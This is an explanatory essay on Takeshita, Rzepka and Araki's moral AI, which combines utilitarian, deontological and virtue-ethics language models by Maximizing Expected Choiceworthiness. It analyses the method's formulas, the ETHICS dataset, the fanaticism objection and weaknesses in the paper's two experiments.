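# Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki's Moral AI That Combines Several Ethical Theories

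## What the authors proposed and the problem it addresses

Masashi Takeshita, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki of Hokkaido University in Japan use "moral AI" to mean an AI system built to make moral judgments. Their 2023 paper, *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, proposed one that draws on several ethical theories at once. The system takes a sentence of context and a set of possible actions. Three language models score each action, one for utilitarianism, one for deontology and one for virtue ethics. Each score represents the action's choiceworthiness, meaning how strongly the theory favours it. The system then combines the scores using a rule from philosophy, Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness (MEC), and ranks the actions.

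The authors posted the paper to arXiv in June 2023. It also appears in the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Ethics and Trust in Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), from the ETHAICS workshop held alongside the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Macao on 21 August 2023. Takeshita, then a doctoral student, later revised the account in Japanese as chapter 4 of a thesis that Rzepka supervised, *Implementation of Commonsense Morality in Artificial Intelligence and Its Critical Evaluation* (2025). The thesis's publication list misdates the workshop paper to 2021. Both versions report the same experiments and figures. The revisions are mostly philosophical, with a fuller account of moral uncertainty and a different label for the design.

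A Moral AI in this sense makes moral judgments but need not act on its own. Much of the earlier philosophical work concerned the more ambitious idea of an artificial moral agent, which makes moral judgments and carries them out without supervision. Takeshita cites a survey in which about 80 per cent of the studies of such agents included no implementation or test, and treats a system that only judges as the more realistic goal. In one case from the thesis, a patient refuses medicine from a care robot and may die without it, so respect for the patient's autonomy conflicts with the duty to help. Takeshita argues that medical staff cannot always make the decision, so AI has to be able to make moral judgments itself. Takeshita and colleagues, however, describe their own model as a decision-support tool and advise users against relying on its output to make decisions.

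### The three theories

A normative theory is a general account of what makes actions right or wrong. Utilitarianism has the simplest formula. *JETHICS* (2025), a paper on a Japanese moral dataset that Takeshita also developed in the thesis, defines utilitarianism as the view that an action is right if and only if it maximizes overall well-being. This means that the rightness of an act depends on its outcome, that only the well-being of individuals counts for its own sake, and that the well-being of different individuals adds up to a single total.

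Deontologists judge an act by whether it conforms to a moral norm. On this view, a lie is wrong because a norm forbids lying, regardless of how the lie affects total happiness. Some norms depend on who the agent is. For example, parents owe their own children a kind of protection that they do not owe to every child. Many deontologists also treat some duties as *prima facie*, meaning binding unless a weightier consideration overrides them.

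The central question in virtue ethics is what sort of person to be, and whether an act is right depends on the answer. In the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse's version, an action is right if and only if a virtuous person would characteristically do it in the circumstances.

The theories often agree, but they can conflict. Suppose a friend will die unless someone tells a lie. A utilitarian will almost certainly favour the lie, because a death reduces well-being far more than a falsehood does. Kant's strict duty never to lie forbids it. A deontologist who regards honesty as a *prima facie* duty can permit it, because the friend's life overrides that duty. A virtue ethicist has to ask what an honest and compassionate person would do, and here those two virtues conflict. Deontologists can therefore disagree with each other as well as with followers of other theories, which complicates any attempt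 to build a single model of deontology.

### Building morality from rules or from cases

The two basic ways to put morality into a machine are usually called top-down and bottom-up, terms that come from Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and their co-authors. A top-down designer gives the machine a general principle, such as the utilitarian formula, and has it deduce what to do in each situation. A bottom-up designer has the machine learn the pattern from many examples or by trial and error. Hybrid designs combine learning from cases with rules that guide or correct what the machine has learned.

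Rzepka and Araki had taken a bottom-up approach before 2023. According to Takeshita, their earlier program took a sentence, varied the form of its verb, searched a large collection of blogs for matching passages, and measured how positive or negative the surrounding words were. If bloggers wrote about an act with distaste, the program counted the act as bad.

The best-known bottom-up system of the period was Delphi. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe training it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments of everyday situations. A user types in a situation or a question, and Delphi returns a short verdict or a yes-or-no answer. It labels killing a bear "wrong", killing a bear to save a child "okay", and killing a bear to please a child "wrong". On Norm Bank examples held out from training, Delphi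 matched the crowdworkers' answer 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3.

Delphi's target is commonsense morality, the moral judgments that ordinary people make without appeal to a theory. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe the annotators who supplied these judgments as mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. They give two reasons for working bottom-up. Abstract rules are hard for a machine to apply when they conflict, as "do not lie" and "do not hurt your loved ones" do when a lie would spare someone's feelings. A designer who picks the rules also builds in their own values, and collecting many people's verdicts on simple cases reduces this influence. They accept that examples alone will reproduce the crowd's prejudices, and they expect machine morality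 to need top-down constraints as well.

Takeshita and colleagues call a purely bottom-up approach conservative because a system that copies commonsense morality also copies its mistakes and cannot correct them. (The thesis later develops this objection using the treatment of animals.) They propose drawing on normative ethics, whose theories can contradict common opinion. The risk of copying mistakes is a good reason to want a second source of moral guidance, but it doesn't show that the theories are right where they disagree with common opinion. Much also depends on how a theory is put into a language model.

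### Where the theories come from: the ETHICS dataset

The authors took their training examples from ETHICS. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced this English dataset of more than 130,000 examples to measure how well language models predict widely shared moral judgments. It has separate parts for justice, utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics and commonsense morality. Crowdworkers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote most of the items. Other workers then relabelled the items, and the researchers threw out those on which the workers disagreed.

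Takeshita and colleagues trained one model on each of three parts:

| Part of ETHICS | What a model has to judge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism (about 23,000 pairs) | Which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it | Eating an apple that looked sweet but was sour ranks above eating a detergent pod that looked sweet but was sour |
| Deontology (about 25,000 examples) | Whether a duty follows from a role, or whether an excuse defeats a request | For a high-school teacher, giving students feedback is a reasonable duty; cooking them dinner is not |
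| Virtue ethics (almost 40,000 scenario-trait pairs) | Whether a character trait fits what someone did | A man runs towards an elevator and Eric presses the close-door button: "rude" fits, "polite" does not |

The examples show that the ETHICS dataset differs considerably from the theories it takes its names from. Utilitarianism concerns the total well-being of everyone an action affects, but the workers judged how pleasant a situation would be for one person in it, which is only part of what a utilitarian needs to assess. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They used ETHICS because they knew of no other dataset based on ethical theories.

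Hendrycks and colleagues also deliberately left out ambiguous dilemmas. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong in ETHICS, even though a firefighter might have good reason to do it. Leaving out ambiguous cases keeps the labels clear, but it also means that the models train on few cases like the life-saving lie, where the theories disagree and a method for combining them would be most needed.

Language models have improved a great deal since ETHICS (2020) and Delphi (2021). Hendrycks and colleagues found the performance of language models at the time "low but promising". By the time of the thesis, when Takeshita tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on JETHICS, the Japanese counterpart of ETHICS, it scored about 90 per cent on every task, though it still made mistakes about norms specific to Japan.

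Takeshita's label for the design changed because the design depends on crowdworkers. In 2023 Takeshita and colleagues called it top-down because they train a model for each moral theory, and they offered it as a complement to bottom-up work like Delphi. In chapter 4 of the thesis, Takeshita calls the same system a hybrid. It is top-down because each model corresponds to a theory, and bottom-up because each model learns from cases that ordinary people labelled. The thesis is not quite consistent, since Takeshita still calls the chapter 4 method top-down in chapter 2.

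"Hybrid" seems the better word, because the system contains neither the utilitarian formula nor a list of duties from which it could deduce a verdict. Theory enters through the division into three parts, the kind of question workers answer for each part, and the rule that combines the scores. The moral content of the labels comes from ordinary people, much as it does in Delphi. Takeshita concedes at the end of the chapter that the approach still rests partly on commonsense morality. The 2023 motive therefore carries over only in part, because a mistake that most crowdworkers share can enter all three models.

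### Not knowing which theory is right

A designer with better data would still have to decide which ethical theory to trust. Philosophers have not agreed on one, and perhaps no discovery about the world would bring them to agree. Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral claims or theories are true, even when all the other facts are known.

Takeshita separates moral uncertainty from ordinary uncertainty with an example about eating octopus. Two people, P and Q, disagree about whether eating octopus is wrong. Both think it would be wrong if octopuses feel pain, but neither has good evidence about whether they do. Their dispute is about a fact of biology, so they would agree that eating octopus is wrong if they had convincing evidence that octopuses feel pain.

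Another pair, X and Y, agree that octopuses feel pain. X thinks this pain does not matter morally because an octopus is not human, while Y thinks it matters whatever the species. More biology will not resolve their disagreement, because it is about a moral claim. Takeshita traces the disagreement to uncertainty about whether that claim is true.

Disagreement is not quite the same as uncertainty, though, since X and Y might each be entirely sure of their own view. The clearest case of uncertainty is a third person who has heard both, cannot tell who is right, and has to decide whether to eat octopus. If Y is right, people who regularly eat octopus ought to change how they live, and they must choose whether to do so before anyone has settled the question.

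If a Moral AI uses only one ethical theory and that theory is wrong, its judgments may be wrong too. To avoid relying on a single theory, Takeshita and colleagues built a system that gives each of several theories a weight, called its credence, and ranks actions by the weighted sum of the theories' scores. Philosophers had already proposed this rule, including for use in machines, but according to Takeshita and colleagues, nobody had yet built and tested such a system.

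## The argument from moral uncertainty and the rule for combining theories

Takeshita and colleagues take their case for using several theories mainly from Kyle Bogosian's *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines* (2017). Bogosian pointed out two problems that moral disagreement causes for building moral machines. The first is that engineers, policymakers and philosophers who disagree find it hard to cooperate, and their work can turn into a contest between ideologies. The second is that when many theories have serious supporters, any one of them is probably wrong, so a machine that follows a single theory is unlikely to judge correctly.

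Some philosophers avoid top-down designs because of these poor odds. Takeshita and colleagues reply that bottom-up designs, which learn from people's judgments, cannot settle dilemmas or politically divisive issues because people disagree about them.

However, a theory that is probably false doesn't necessarily give judgments that are probably wrong, because a false theory can still reach the right verdict. If utilitarians, deontologists and virtue ethicists all condemn an act, a machine that follows any one of their theories will condemn it too, and will be right whichever of the three is true. Bogosian's statistical point therefore matters mainly where the theories conflict.

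### Why the authors chose MEC

Takeshita and colleagues give three reasons for using MEC in a Moral AI. One is that researchers can check a model built on an ethical theory. Whether an action maximizes well-being has an answer in principle, so a researcher can mark a utilitarian model's output as right or wrong by utilitarian standards. There is no such standard for a model of commonsense morality on questions that divide people. Checking works better for utilitarianism than for deontology, because a researcher has to pick a version of deontology before marking an answer about the life-saving lie.

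MEC can also use any model that scores the available actions, including Delphi and future models. The models do not have to represent ethical theories. To reflect cultural differences, a developer could train a Delphi-like model for each culture and combine the results. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki had not tried this, and they concede that such models would be hard to check, for the same reason that Delphi is.

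Adding a model also means choosing its credence. If a developer gives every model equal weight and adds a second utilitarian model to the original three, utilitarianism's share of the total weight rises from a third to a half. To avoid this, the developer would have to split the original utilitarian weight between the two models.

In the thesis, Takeshita goes further and argues that MEC solves both of Bogosian's problems. Takeshita argues that it helps people cooperate because those who agree to use it can each have their own theory included. They would still have to agree on MEC itself and on the credences. Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge, who edited the journal issue that carried Bogosian's paper, doubted this kind of procedure in their introduction, *Minds and Machines Special Edition*. They thought it would appeal more to consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes and are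 more open to compromise, than to people with absolute principles. Someone who believes that lying is always forbidden has little reason to accept a sum in which other theories can outweigh the ban. The editors also observed that a procedure for deciding between supporters of rival theories may belong to politics rather than morality.

### The four steps

MEC has to combine theories that provide different amounts of information. A cardinal theory measures how much better one action is than another, while an ordinal theory only ranks them. Takeshita and colleagues describe utilitarianism as typically cardinal and deontology as typically ordinal. Some cardinal theories are also comparable, meaning a point on one theory's scale is worth the same as a point on the other's. Two versions of utilitarianism might be comparable.

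In the formulas below, $C(T_i)$ is the credence of theory $T_i$, $CW_i(A)$ is the choiceworthiness of action $A$ according to that theory, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of available actions.

**1. Merge the comparable cardinal theories.** The merged theory $K$ gets their combined credence, and its scores are their credence-weighted averages:

$$C(T_K)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} C(T_i), \qquad CW_K(A)=\frac{1}{C(T_K)}\sum_{i=1}^{k} C(T_i)\,CW_i(A)$$

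For example, if a theory with credence 0.3 gives an action 10 points and a comparable theory with credence 0.1 gives it 2, the merged theory has credence 0.4 and gives the action 8 points.

**2. Turn ordinal rankings into numbers.** An action's score is the number of actions ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. This is a version of the Borda count, a voting method:

$$CW_o^B(A)=|\{x\in\mathcal{A}: CW_o(x)<CW_o(A)\}|-|\{x\in\mathcal{A}: CW_o(x)>CW_o(A)\}|$$

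**3. Put the theories on the same scale.** The system divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread:

$$CW_i^N(A)=\frac{CW_i(A)}{\sigma(CW_i(\mathcal{G}))}$$

For an ordinal theory, the scores in this formula are the Borda scores from step 2. The set $\mathcal{G}$ contains the actions used to measure the spread. This step stops a theory from gaining influence just because its numbers are larger.

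**4. Add up the results, weighted by credence:**

$$CW^E(A)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} CW_i^N(A)\,C(T_i)$$

The action with the highest total wins.

Takeshita and colleagues set all the credences to 1. Bogosian had suggested using the share of philosophers who support each theory, and the PhilPapers survey of philosophers found nearly equal support: 32 per cent for consequentialism, 31 per cent for deontology and 37 per cent for virtue ethics. Only the ratios between credences affect the ranking, so three credences of 1 have the same effect as three credences of one third. Utilitarianism is only one kind of consequentialism, so the 32 per cent figure may overstate support for utilitarianism.

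### A worked example

Suppose there are three actions, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the three theories have equal credence. Utilitarianism gives them 10, 8 and 0 points. Deontology ranks them $b$, $c$, $a$, and virtue ethics ranks them $a$, $b$, $c$. Only one theory is cardinal, so step 1 has nothing to merge. In step 2, each ordinal theory gives 2 points to its top action, 0 to the middle one and −2 to the last. The standard deviations are about 4.32 for the utilitarian scores and 1.63 for each set of Borda scores.

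Each cell below shows a score before and after division by the standard deviation. The totals use a credence of 1 for each theory and come from the unrounded figures.

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Virtue ethics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 10 → 2.31 | −2 → −1.22 | 2 → 1.22 | 2.31 |
| $b$ | 8 → 1.85 | 2 → 1.22 | 0 → 0 | 3.08 |
| $c$ | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | −2 → −1.22 | −1.22 |

MEC selects $b$, although two of the three theories rank $a$ first. Utilitarianism ranks $b$ a close second, and deontology ranks $b$ first and $a$ last.

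### The action most likely to be right

The example also tests Takeshita's answer to Bogosian's statistical problem. Takeshita points out that MEC has the same form as expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. Takeshita argues that if a theory's credence is the probability that it is correct, then maximizing expected choiceworthiness also maximizes the probability of judging correctly.

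This is a mistake. Suppose that exactly one of the three theories is true, that each has a one-third chance, and that the right action is the one the true theory ranks first. Action $a$ then has a 2/3 probability of being right, because both utilitarianism and virtue ethics rank it first, while action $b$ has a 1/3 probability, because only deontology does. MEC still picks $b$ because it chooses the action with the highest average score across the theories, not the one most likely to be right.

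In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) discuss a rule they call My Favorite Option, which does maximize the chance of acting rightly, by choosing the action most likely to be permissible. They reject it because it ignores how much is at stake. Suppose someone has 51 per cent credence in a theory on which option A is permissible and option B is slightly wrong, and 49 per cent credence in a theory on which A is gravely wrong and B is permissible. My Favorite Option selects A. MacAskill and colleagues prefer B because, although it is slightly more likely to be wrong, the possible wrong is much less serious.

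The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, is treating a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which. Suppose a cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100. Drugs B and C then each have an expected value of 0, and drug A has one of 90. Jill should prescribe A, even though it is the only drug she knows is not the best.

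MacAskill and colleagues argue that we should treat moral uncertainty in the same way. In one of their examples, Sophie is sure that eating a chicken would be wrong if chickens are persons, but she does not know whether they are. She also does not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which experiences make something a person. They argue that it would be strange if she had to find out which kind of doubt she had before deciding what to eat.

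This is a good argument for taking stakes into account, and it gives a reason to choose $b$ in the worked example as a compromise. But the compromise lowers the chance of choosing the right action, so the argument cannot support Takeshita's claim about probability. Also, MacAskill and colleagues make this argument for theories whose scores are already comparable. In Takeshita's system, the scores become comparable only through division by standard deviations, so a lot depends on how the system measures those deviations.

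### What happens when there are only two actions

Suppose a theory gives two actions the scores $x$ and $y$, with $x$ larger than $y$. Each score is $(x-y)/2$ away from their average, so the standard deviation is also $(x-y)/2$. After step 3, the gap between the two actions is

$$\frac{x-y}{(x-y)/2}=2$$

The gap is 2 whatever the original scores were. A utilitarian choice between 10 and 9 has the same effect on the total as a choice between 10 and −1,000. Ordinal theories give the same result, because their Borda scores are 1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 1. (If a theory scores both actions equally, the standard deviation is zero and the formula breaks down, so a programmer would need an extra rule, such as leaving that theory out.)

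Each theory therefore has a vote of fixed size, and MEC with equal credences becomes a majority vote. Using the survey percentages as credences would not change this, since any two of 32, 31 and 37 add up to more than the third. With unequal credences, MEC picks the action whose supporting theories have the larger total credence, so it becomes My Favorite Option. Takeshita's claim about probability is then true, but the system also selects option A in the 51–49 case, the choice MacAskill and colleagues introduced MEC to avoid.

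This result comes from Takeshita and colleagues' choice of $\mathcal{G}$. Bogosian recommended measuring the spread over a broad set of representative actions, including many not available in the decision at hand. This would show whether a choice is important by a theory's own standards. Suppose utilitarian scores have a standard deviation of 50 across such a set. A difference of 1 point between two actions would then shrink to 0.02, while a difference of 100 points would become 2. Takeshita and colleagues used only the available actions because it is hard to decide which actions are representative. They acknowledge that this makes the scores depend on which options are available.

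Removing an option can also change which of the others wins. In the worked example, no theory puts $c$ first, and MEC picks $b$. Without $c$, the choice is a majority vote, which $a$ wins by two theories to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists contraction consistency among the axioms of expected utility theory. Under this principle, an option that is permissible in a set should still be permissible in any subset that includes it. Takeshita's version of MEC breaks this principle, so it resembles expected utility theory less closely than the thesis suggests. A system that ranked and scaled actions once, over a fixed broad set, would avoid the problem, because the scores of $a$ and $b$ would not depend on whether $c$ was available.

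### Theories with enormous stakes

A common objection to MEC is that it allows fanaticism, where a theory with very low credence can control the decision if it assigns high enough stakes. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. The right room contains one collapsed person, and the left room has a 50 per cent chance of containing four people, so going left would save two people on average. The robot has 99 per cent credence in a version of utilitarianism and 1 per cent in a version of deontology with an overriding duty to save the person in immediate danger.

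| | Utilitarianism (credence 0.99) | Deontology (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although it is almost certain that it ought to go left. Szabo and colleagues prove that MEC always has this weakness when the theories share a scale. For any set of actions and theories, an added theory can determine the final ranking, however little credence it has, if the differences between its scores for the actions are large enough.

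Takeshita's version avoids this result because step 3 rescales the theories. In the robot's case, the gap between the two rooms' scores becomes 2 under each theory. After weighting, utilitarianism favours the left room by 1.98 and deontology favours the right room by 0.02, so the robot goes left. More generally, with $n$ available actions, two scores under the same theory can differ by at most $\sqrt{2n}$ standard deviations. A theory with 1 per cent credence can therefore shift a comparison between two of ten actions by at most about 0.045. It can still break a near-tie, but Szabo and colleagues do not count tie-breaking as fanaticism.

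They do not find this kind of rescaling satisfactory, however, because they think large differences in scores can reflect what a theory holds to be important, such as an absolute ban on torture. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this information along with the fanaticism. In a choice between two actions, the division removes all of it, including the high stakes that justified a compromise in the 51–49 case. A broad $\mathcal{G}$ would keep more of the information, but some of the danger of fanaticism would return. If a theory's scores for the representative actions were close together, a rare emergency outside the set could still produce an enormous gap.

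Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki have a practical reason to rescale that does not depend on this dispute. Their three language models produce numbers on different scales, and a large number from the utilitarian model need not mean that a utilitarian would think much is at stake. Without step 3, that model could outweigh the other two just because its outputs were larger.

Szabo and colleagues propose changing how the scores are combined instead. One of their rules trims the most extreme scores, up to a chosen share of the total credence, before taking the average. If that share is 10 per cent, the robot ignores deontology and goes left. Another rule picks the action with the highest median score, weighted by credence. They prove that this rule is never fanatical, but once one theory has more than half the credence, the others have no influence, however much is at stake according to them. They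 suggest that moderate trimming is probably the best compromise. On the rescaled scores in the worked example, $a$ and $b$ tie under the median rule, with a median of 1.22 each.

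## What the two experiments measured and found

Takeshita and colleagues built the three models that supply MEC's scores from DeBERTa-v3-large, a Microsoft language model. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each of the three parts of ETHICS. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. DeBERTa had already learned general English through training in which one network replaces some words in a text with guesses and another learns to spot the replacements.

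The researchers lacked the computing power to fine-tune T5-11B, the much larger model that Delphi is built on. In the thesis, Takeshita says the finished system is about a tenth of Delphi's size.

### How each output became a score

The utilitarian model produces one number for each sentence, and MEC takes that number as the action's choiceworthiness. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose construction Takeshita's team followed, trained models of this kind on pairs of scenarios that crowdworkers had ranked by pleasantness. If $s_1$ is the more pleasant scenario and $U$ is the model's number, training reduces the quantity

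$$-\log \sigma\big(U(s_1)-U(s_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

which gets smaller as $U(s_1)$ rises above $U(s_2)$.

The pairs show the model which scenario is better, but not by how much. Yet MEC treats utilitarian scores as cardinal, so the sizes of the gaps between them matter whenever there are more than two options. Hendrycks and colleagues found absurd scores in their own RoBERTa-large model. It gave winning 100,000 dollars a utility of 15.2 and winning 101,101 dollars only 11.5, and it rated the death of everyone on Earth as better than a severe car accident. DeBERTa is a later model and may do better, but Takeshita's team tested only whether it orders pairs correctly.

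For the deontology model, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki used the format of the role questions in the ETHICS dataset, where one sentence states a role and the next states a supposed duty. They replaced the role with "I am a human" and the duty with the action under consideration, and read the output as the probability that the action is permissible. This probability does not measure how strongly a theory favours an action, so they treated the outputs of ordinal theories only as rankings.

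This applies the model beyond what it learned, because the role questions are about duties, not permissions. For example, ETHICS counts cooking dinner for students as an unreasonable duty for a teacher, but a teacher who did it would do nothing wrong. A model that learned this well might give low scores to harmless actions that nobody has a duty to perform. The deontology part of ETHICS also focuses on special obligations, which arise from roles and requests, rather than general prohibitions such as the one against killing.

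The virtue ethics score required an extra step, in which Takeshita and colleagues listed every character word in the training examples and looked up its sentiment in SenticNet, a database that rates words from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). SenticNet contained 695 of the words. For each action, the model estimates how well each of these words fits, and the sentiment of the best-fitting word becomes the score. If "rude" fits best when Eric closes the elevator door, the action's score is SenticNet's rating for "rude".

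The score depends on only one word, which is a problem when virtues conflict. "Dishonest" and "compassionate" might both fit the lie that saves a friend's life, and a tiny difference in fit would then decide whether the lie scored negative or positive. Sentiment is also a poor measure of virtue. "Shy" and "awkward", which are both among the character words in ETHICS, may sound negative, but neither is a vice.

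### Experiment 1: scores on ETHICS

The researchers first tested each model on new examples from its own part of ETHICS. The dataset has an ordinary test set and a hard one, which Hendrycks's team filtered to make superficial cues less useful. For deontology and virtue ethics, a model gets credit only if it answers every question in a related group correctly. Random guessing therefore scores 6.3 per cent on deontology, the chance of getting four yes-or-no answers right. For utilitarianism, a model only has to put two scenarios in the right order, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

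Each cell below gives the percentage on the ordinary test, then on the hard test.

| Model | Training examples | Deontology | Virtue ethics | Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 6.3 / 6.3 | 8.2 / 8.2 | 50.0 / 50.0 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | Full training set | 64.1 / 37.2 | 64.1 / 37.8 | 81.9 / 67.4 |
| T5-11B | 100 | 16.9 / 11.0 | 1.6 / 0.8 | 82.8 / 70.4 |
| Delphi | 100 | 49.6 / 31.0 | 29.5 / 18.2 | 84.9 / 76.0 |
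| DeBERTa-v3-large | Full training set | 78.0 / 59.4 | 76.3 / 50.9 | 81.6 / 73.6 |

DeBERTa did much better than the older models on deontology and virtue ethics. Its 78.0 per cent on deontology is based on all-or-nothing marking, and would correspond to about 94 per cent of individual answers correct if its errors were independent. The hard-test scores are much lower, and Takeshita and colleagues say the models need to improve before anyone uses them in practice.

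The table does not show that DeBERTa learns ethical theories better than Delphi, because the Delphi and T5 figures come from Jiang and colleagues, who gave each model only 100 examples per task to see how much it could learn from so few. ETHICS has more than 18,000 training examples for deontology and 28,000 for virtue ethics. Even with so little training, Delphi beat DeBERTa on both utilitarianism tests.

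A high score also shows only that a model's answers match those of the crowdworkers, who were not specialists in ethics. For the utilitarian part, Hendrycks and colleagues asked the workers to take the viewpoint of a typical person from the United States. Because the workers rated only one person's well-being, a model that had learned their rankings perfectly could still rate taking the cash from a lost wallet highly, however much the owner lost.

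In the thesis, Takeshita defends the utilitarian part as a test of the ability to recognise an individual's well-being, which utilitarian judgment requires. That is reasonable, but the system has no step for working out who else an action affects or for adding up the results. Judgments of well-being may also be unreliable. When Japanese workers labelled similar pairs for *JETHICS*, their agreement was only 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

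### Combining the models

The researchers then tested all three models on the short items in the commonsense part of ETHICS, which they had not used to fine-tune any of them. Each item describes an action in the first person, and the task is to say whether the action was clearly wrong. The utilitarian model's scores have no natural dividing line between right and wrong, so the researchers chose one using 1,000 commonsense training examples. They set the dividing line at zero for the other two models.

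The utilitarian model got 76.5 per cent of the items right, the deontology model 71.5 per cent and the virtue ethics model 77.1 per cent. MEC got 82.3 per cent. Takeshita and colleagues conclude that judgments based on each theory agree with commonsense morality to some extent. They find this agreement notable for utilitarianism, which has a reputation for being counterintuitive.

The single utilitarian and virtue ethics models could do fairly well on the commonsense task by detecting that a sentence describes something nasty, without any knowledge of either theory, and this could explain their scores. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the task as a difficult form of sentiment prediction, in which a model has to predict how people would react to what someone did. The utilitarian model learned to rate pleasantness, and the virtue ethics score is itself a sentiment rating.

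MEC's advantage of 5.2 points over the best single model may not depend on the theories either. Combining several imperfect classifiers usually improves accuracy, because two of them can outvote the third when it makes a mistake. Suppose three models have accuracies $p_1=0.765$, $p_2=0.715$ and $p_3=0.771$, and their errors are independent. The probability that at least two of them are right is

$$p_1p_2p_3+p_1p_2(1-p_3)+p_1(1-p_2)p_3+(1-p_1)p_2p_3\approx 0.845$$

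If the three models' errors were independent, a simple majority vote would score about 84.5 per cent, slightly more than MEC did. That assumption is generous, since all three models started as the same copy of DeBERTa and learned from the same dataset. If their errors overlapped as much as possible, so that the weaker models failed on every item that a stronger one did, the vote would score 76.5 per cent. MEC's result lies between these figures, as one would expect from an ordinary vote among models whose errors partly overlap.

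Takeshita and colleagues themselves call MEC an ensemble, the usual term for such a combination, and say they expected it to beat the single models because it combines them. To test whether the theories contribute anything, they would have needed to compare MEC with an ensemble of three models unrelated to ethical theories, or with a plain majority vote of their own three. They report neither comparison. Someone who wanted only to predict commonsense judgements could also train a model on them directly. The models that Hendrycks's team fine-tuned on commonsense items scored between 85 and 90 per cent on the ordinary test, although that test included long items as well as short ones.

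It is also unclear how MEC produced its answers. MEC ranks a set of actions, but each test question is about whether a single action is wrong. With only one action, the standard deviation is zero and the calculation fails. The researchers must have given MEC a larger set and turned its ranking into labels, but neither the paper nor the thesis chapter includes the rule for doing this, and the paper doesn't link to any code.

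The missing rule could make a large difference. Crowdworkers wrote the short items in pairs, with one action clearly wrong and the other not. If MEC ranked each pair and labelled the lower action wrong, it had an easier task than the single models. If a model's scores for wrong and acceptable actions follow two bell curves of equal width, a model that classifies 76.5 per cent of single actions correctly will pick out the wrong action from a random pair about 85 per cent of the time. Ranking within pairs could therefore account for the whole improvement. The comparison would be fairer if the researchers instead ranked the entire test set together and chose a cut-off.

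### Experiment 2: three philosophy students

The second experiment compared MEC with Delphi on 20 pairs of sentences from the commonsense test set. Three Japanese PhD students in philosophy, all fluent in English, said whether each theory-based model's output was appropriate according to its theory, and whether the outputs of MEC and Delphi matched their own moral judgments.

Four of the pairs had too little context to judge. On the remaining 16, MEC matched the students' judgments 14 times and Delphi 13 times. The paper does not explain how the three students' answers became a single count for each system.

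A difference of one pair is too small to show which system is better. With so few pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 62 to 98 per cent for MEC and about 54 to 96 per cent for Delphi. The result is still mildly encouraging for MEC, because Delphi is a much larger model. Takeshita and colleagues also expected Delphi to win because it had trained on short commonsense items from ETHICS.

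The theory-based models did well too. The students approved the utilitarian model's output on 12 of 12 pairs, the deontology model's on 13 of 15 and the virtue ethics model's on 17 of 17. The totals differ because each covers only the pairs that all three students could judge for that theory. The researchers take these results as evidence that the models are reliable enough for the experiment.

However, these pairs are a weak test of whether a model follows its theory. If one action is clearly wrong and the other is not, a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist will usually rank them the same way, so a model trained only on common sense might also have scored 12 out of 12 as a "utilitarian". *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a study of which moral theory Delphi's answers fit best, similarly points out that a deontologist and a utilitarian would probably agree that killing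 four people is worse than killing one, so a model that gives this answer could be following either theory. The two theories give different answers when killing one person is the way to save several others.

With two actions in each set, MEC with equal credences is also a majority vote. The students' judgments therefore provide no evidence about what distinguishes MEC from voting, such as its use of the strength of a theory's preferences.

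### Why the students wanted reasons

The students also answered three general questions about the two systems.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is a single answer or a ranking of options preferable? | Single answer: 2; ranking: 1 |
| Which system would help a non-expert in moral deliberation? | MEC more than Delphi: 1; neither: 2 |
| Which system would help an expert? | Neither: 3 |

Those who preferred a single answer said that people care about whether an option is acceptable in itself, not only how it compares with the others. This is a real drawback of MEC's output, because a ranking puts one option first even if both are wrong, and the user cannot tell that neither is acceptable. The third student thought a ranking would be easier to accept, because people may dismiss a system that gives a single answer they didn't expect.

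The students mainly complained that neither system gives reasons, which they considered essential to moral deliberation. Takeshita and colleagues had predicted that MEC would help non-experts but not experts. They thought that showing each theory-based model's verdict alongside the combined ranking would serve as a kind of explanation, which Delphi could not offer. They accept that the students' answers refute this hypothesis.

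The one student who thought MEC would help non-experts said that drawing on several positions seemed more plausible. The researchers say they expected this, because an output that maximizes expected choiceworthiness is more appropriate than one based on a single theory. But they were trying to find out whether MEC's outputs are more appropriate, so they cannot assume it when explaining the result.

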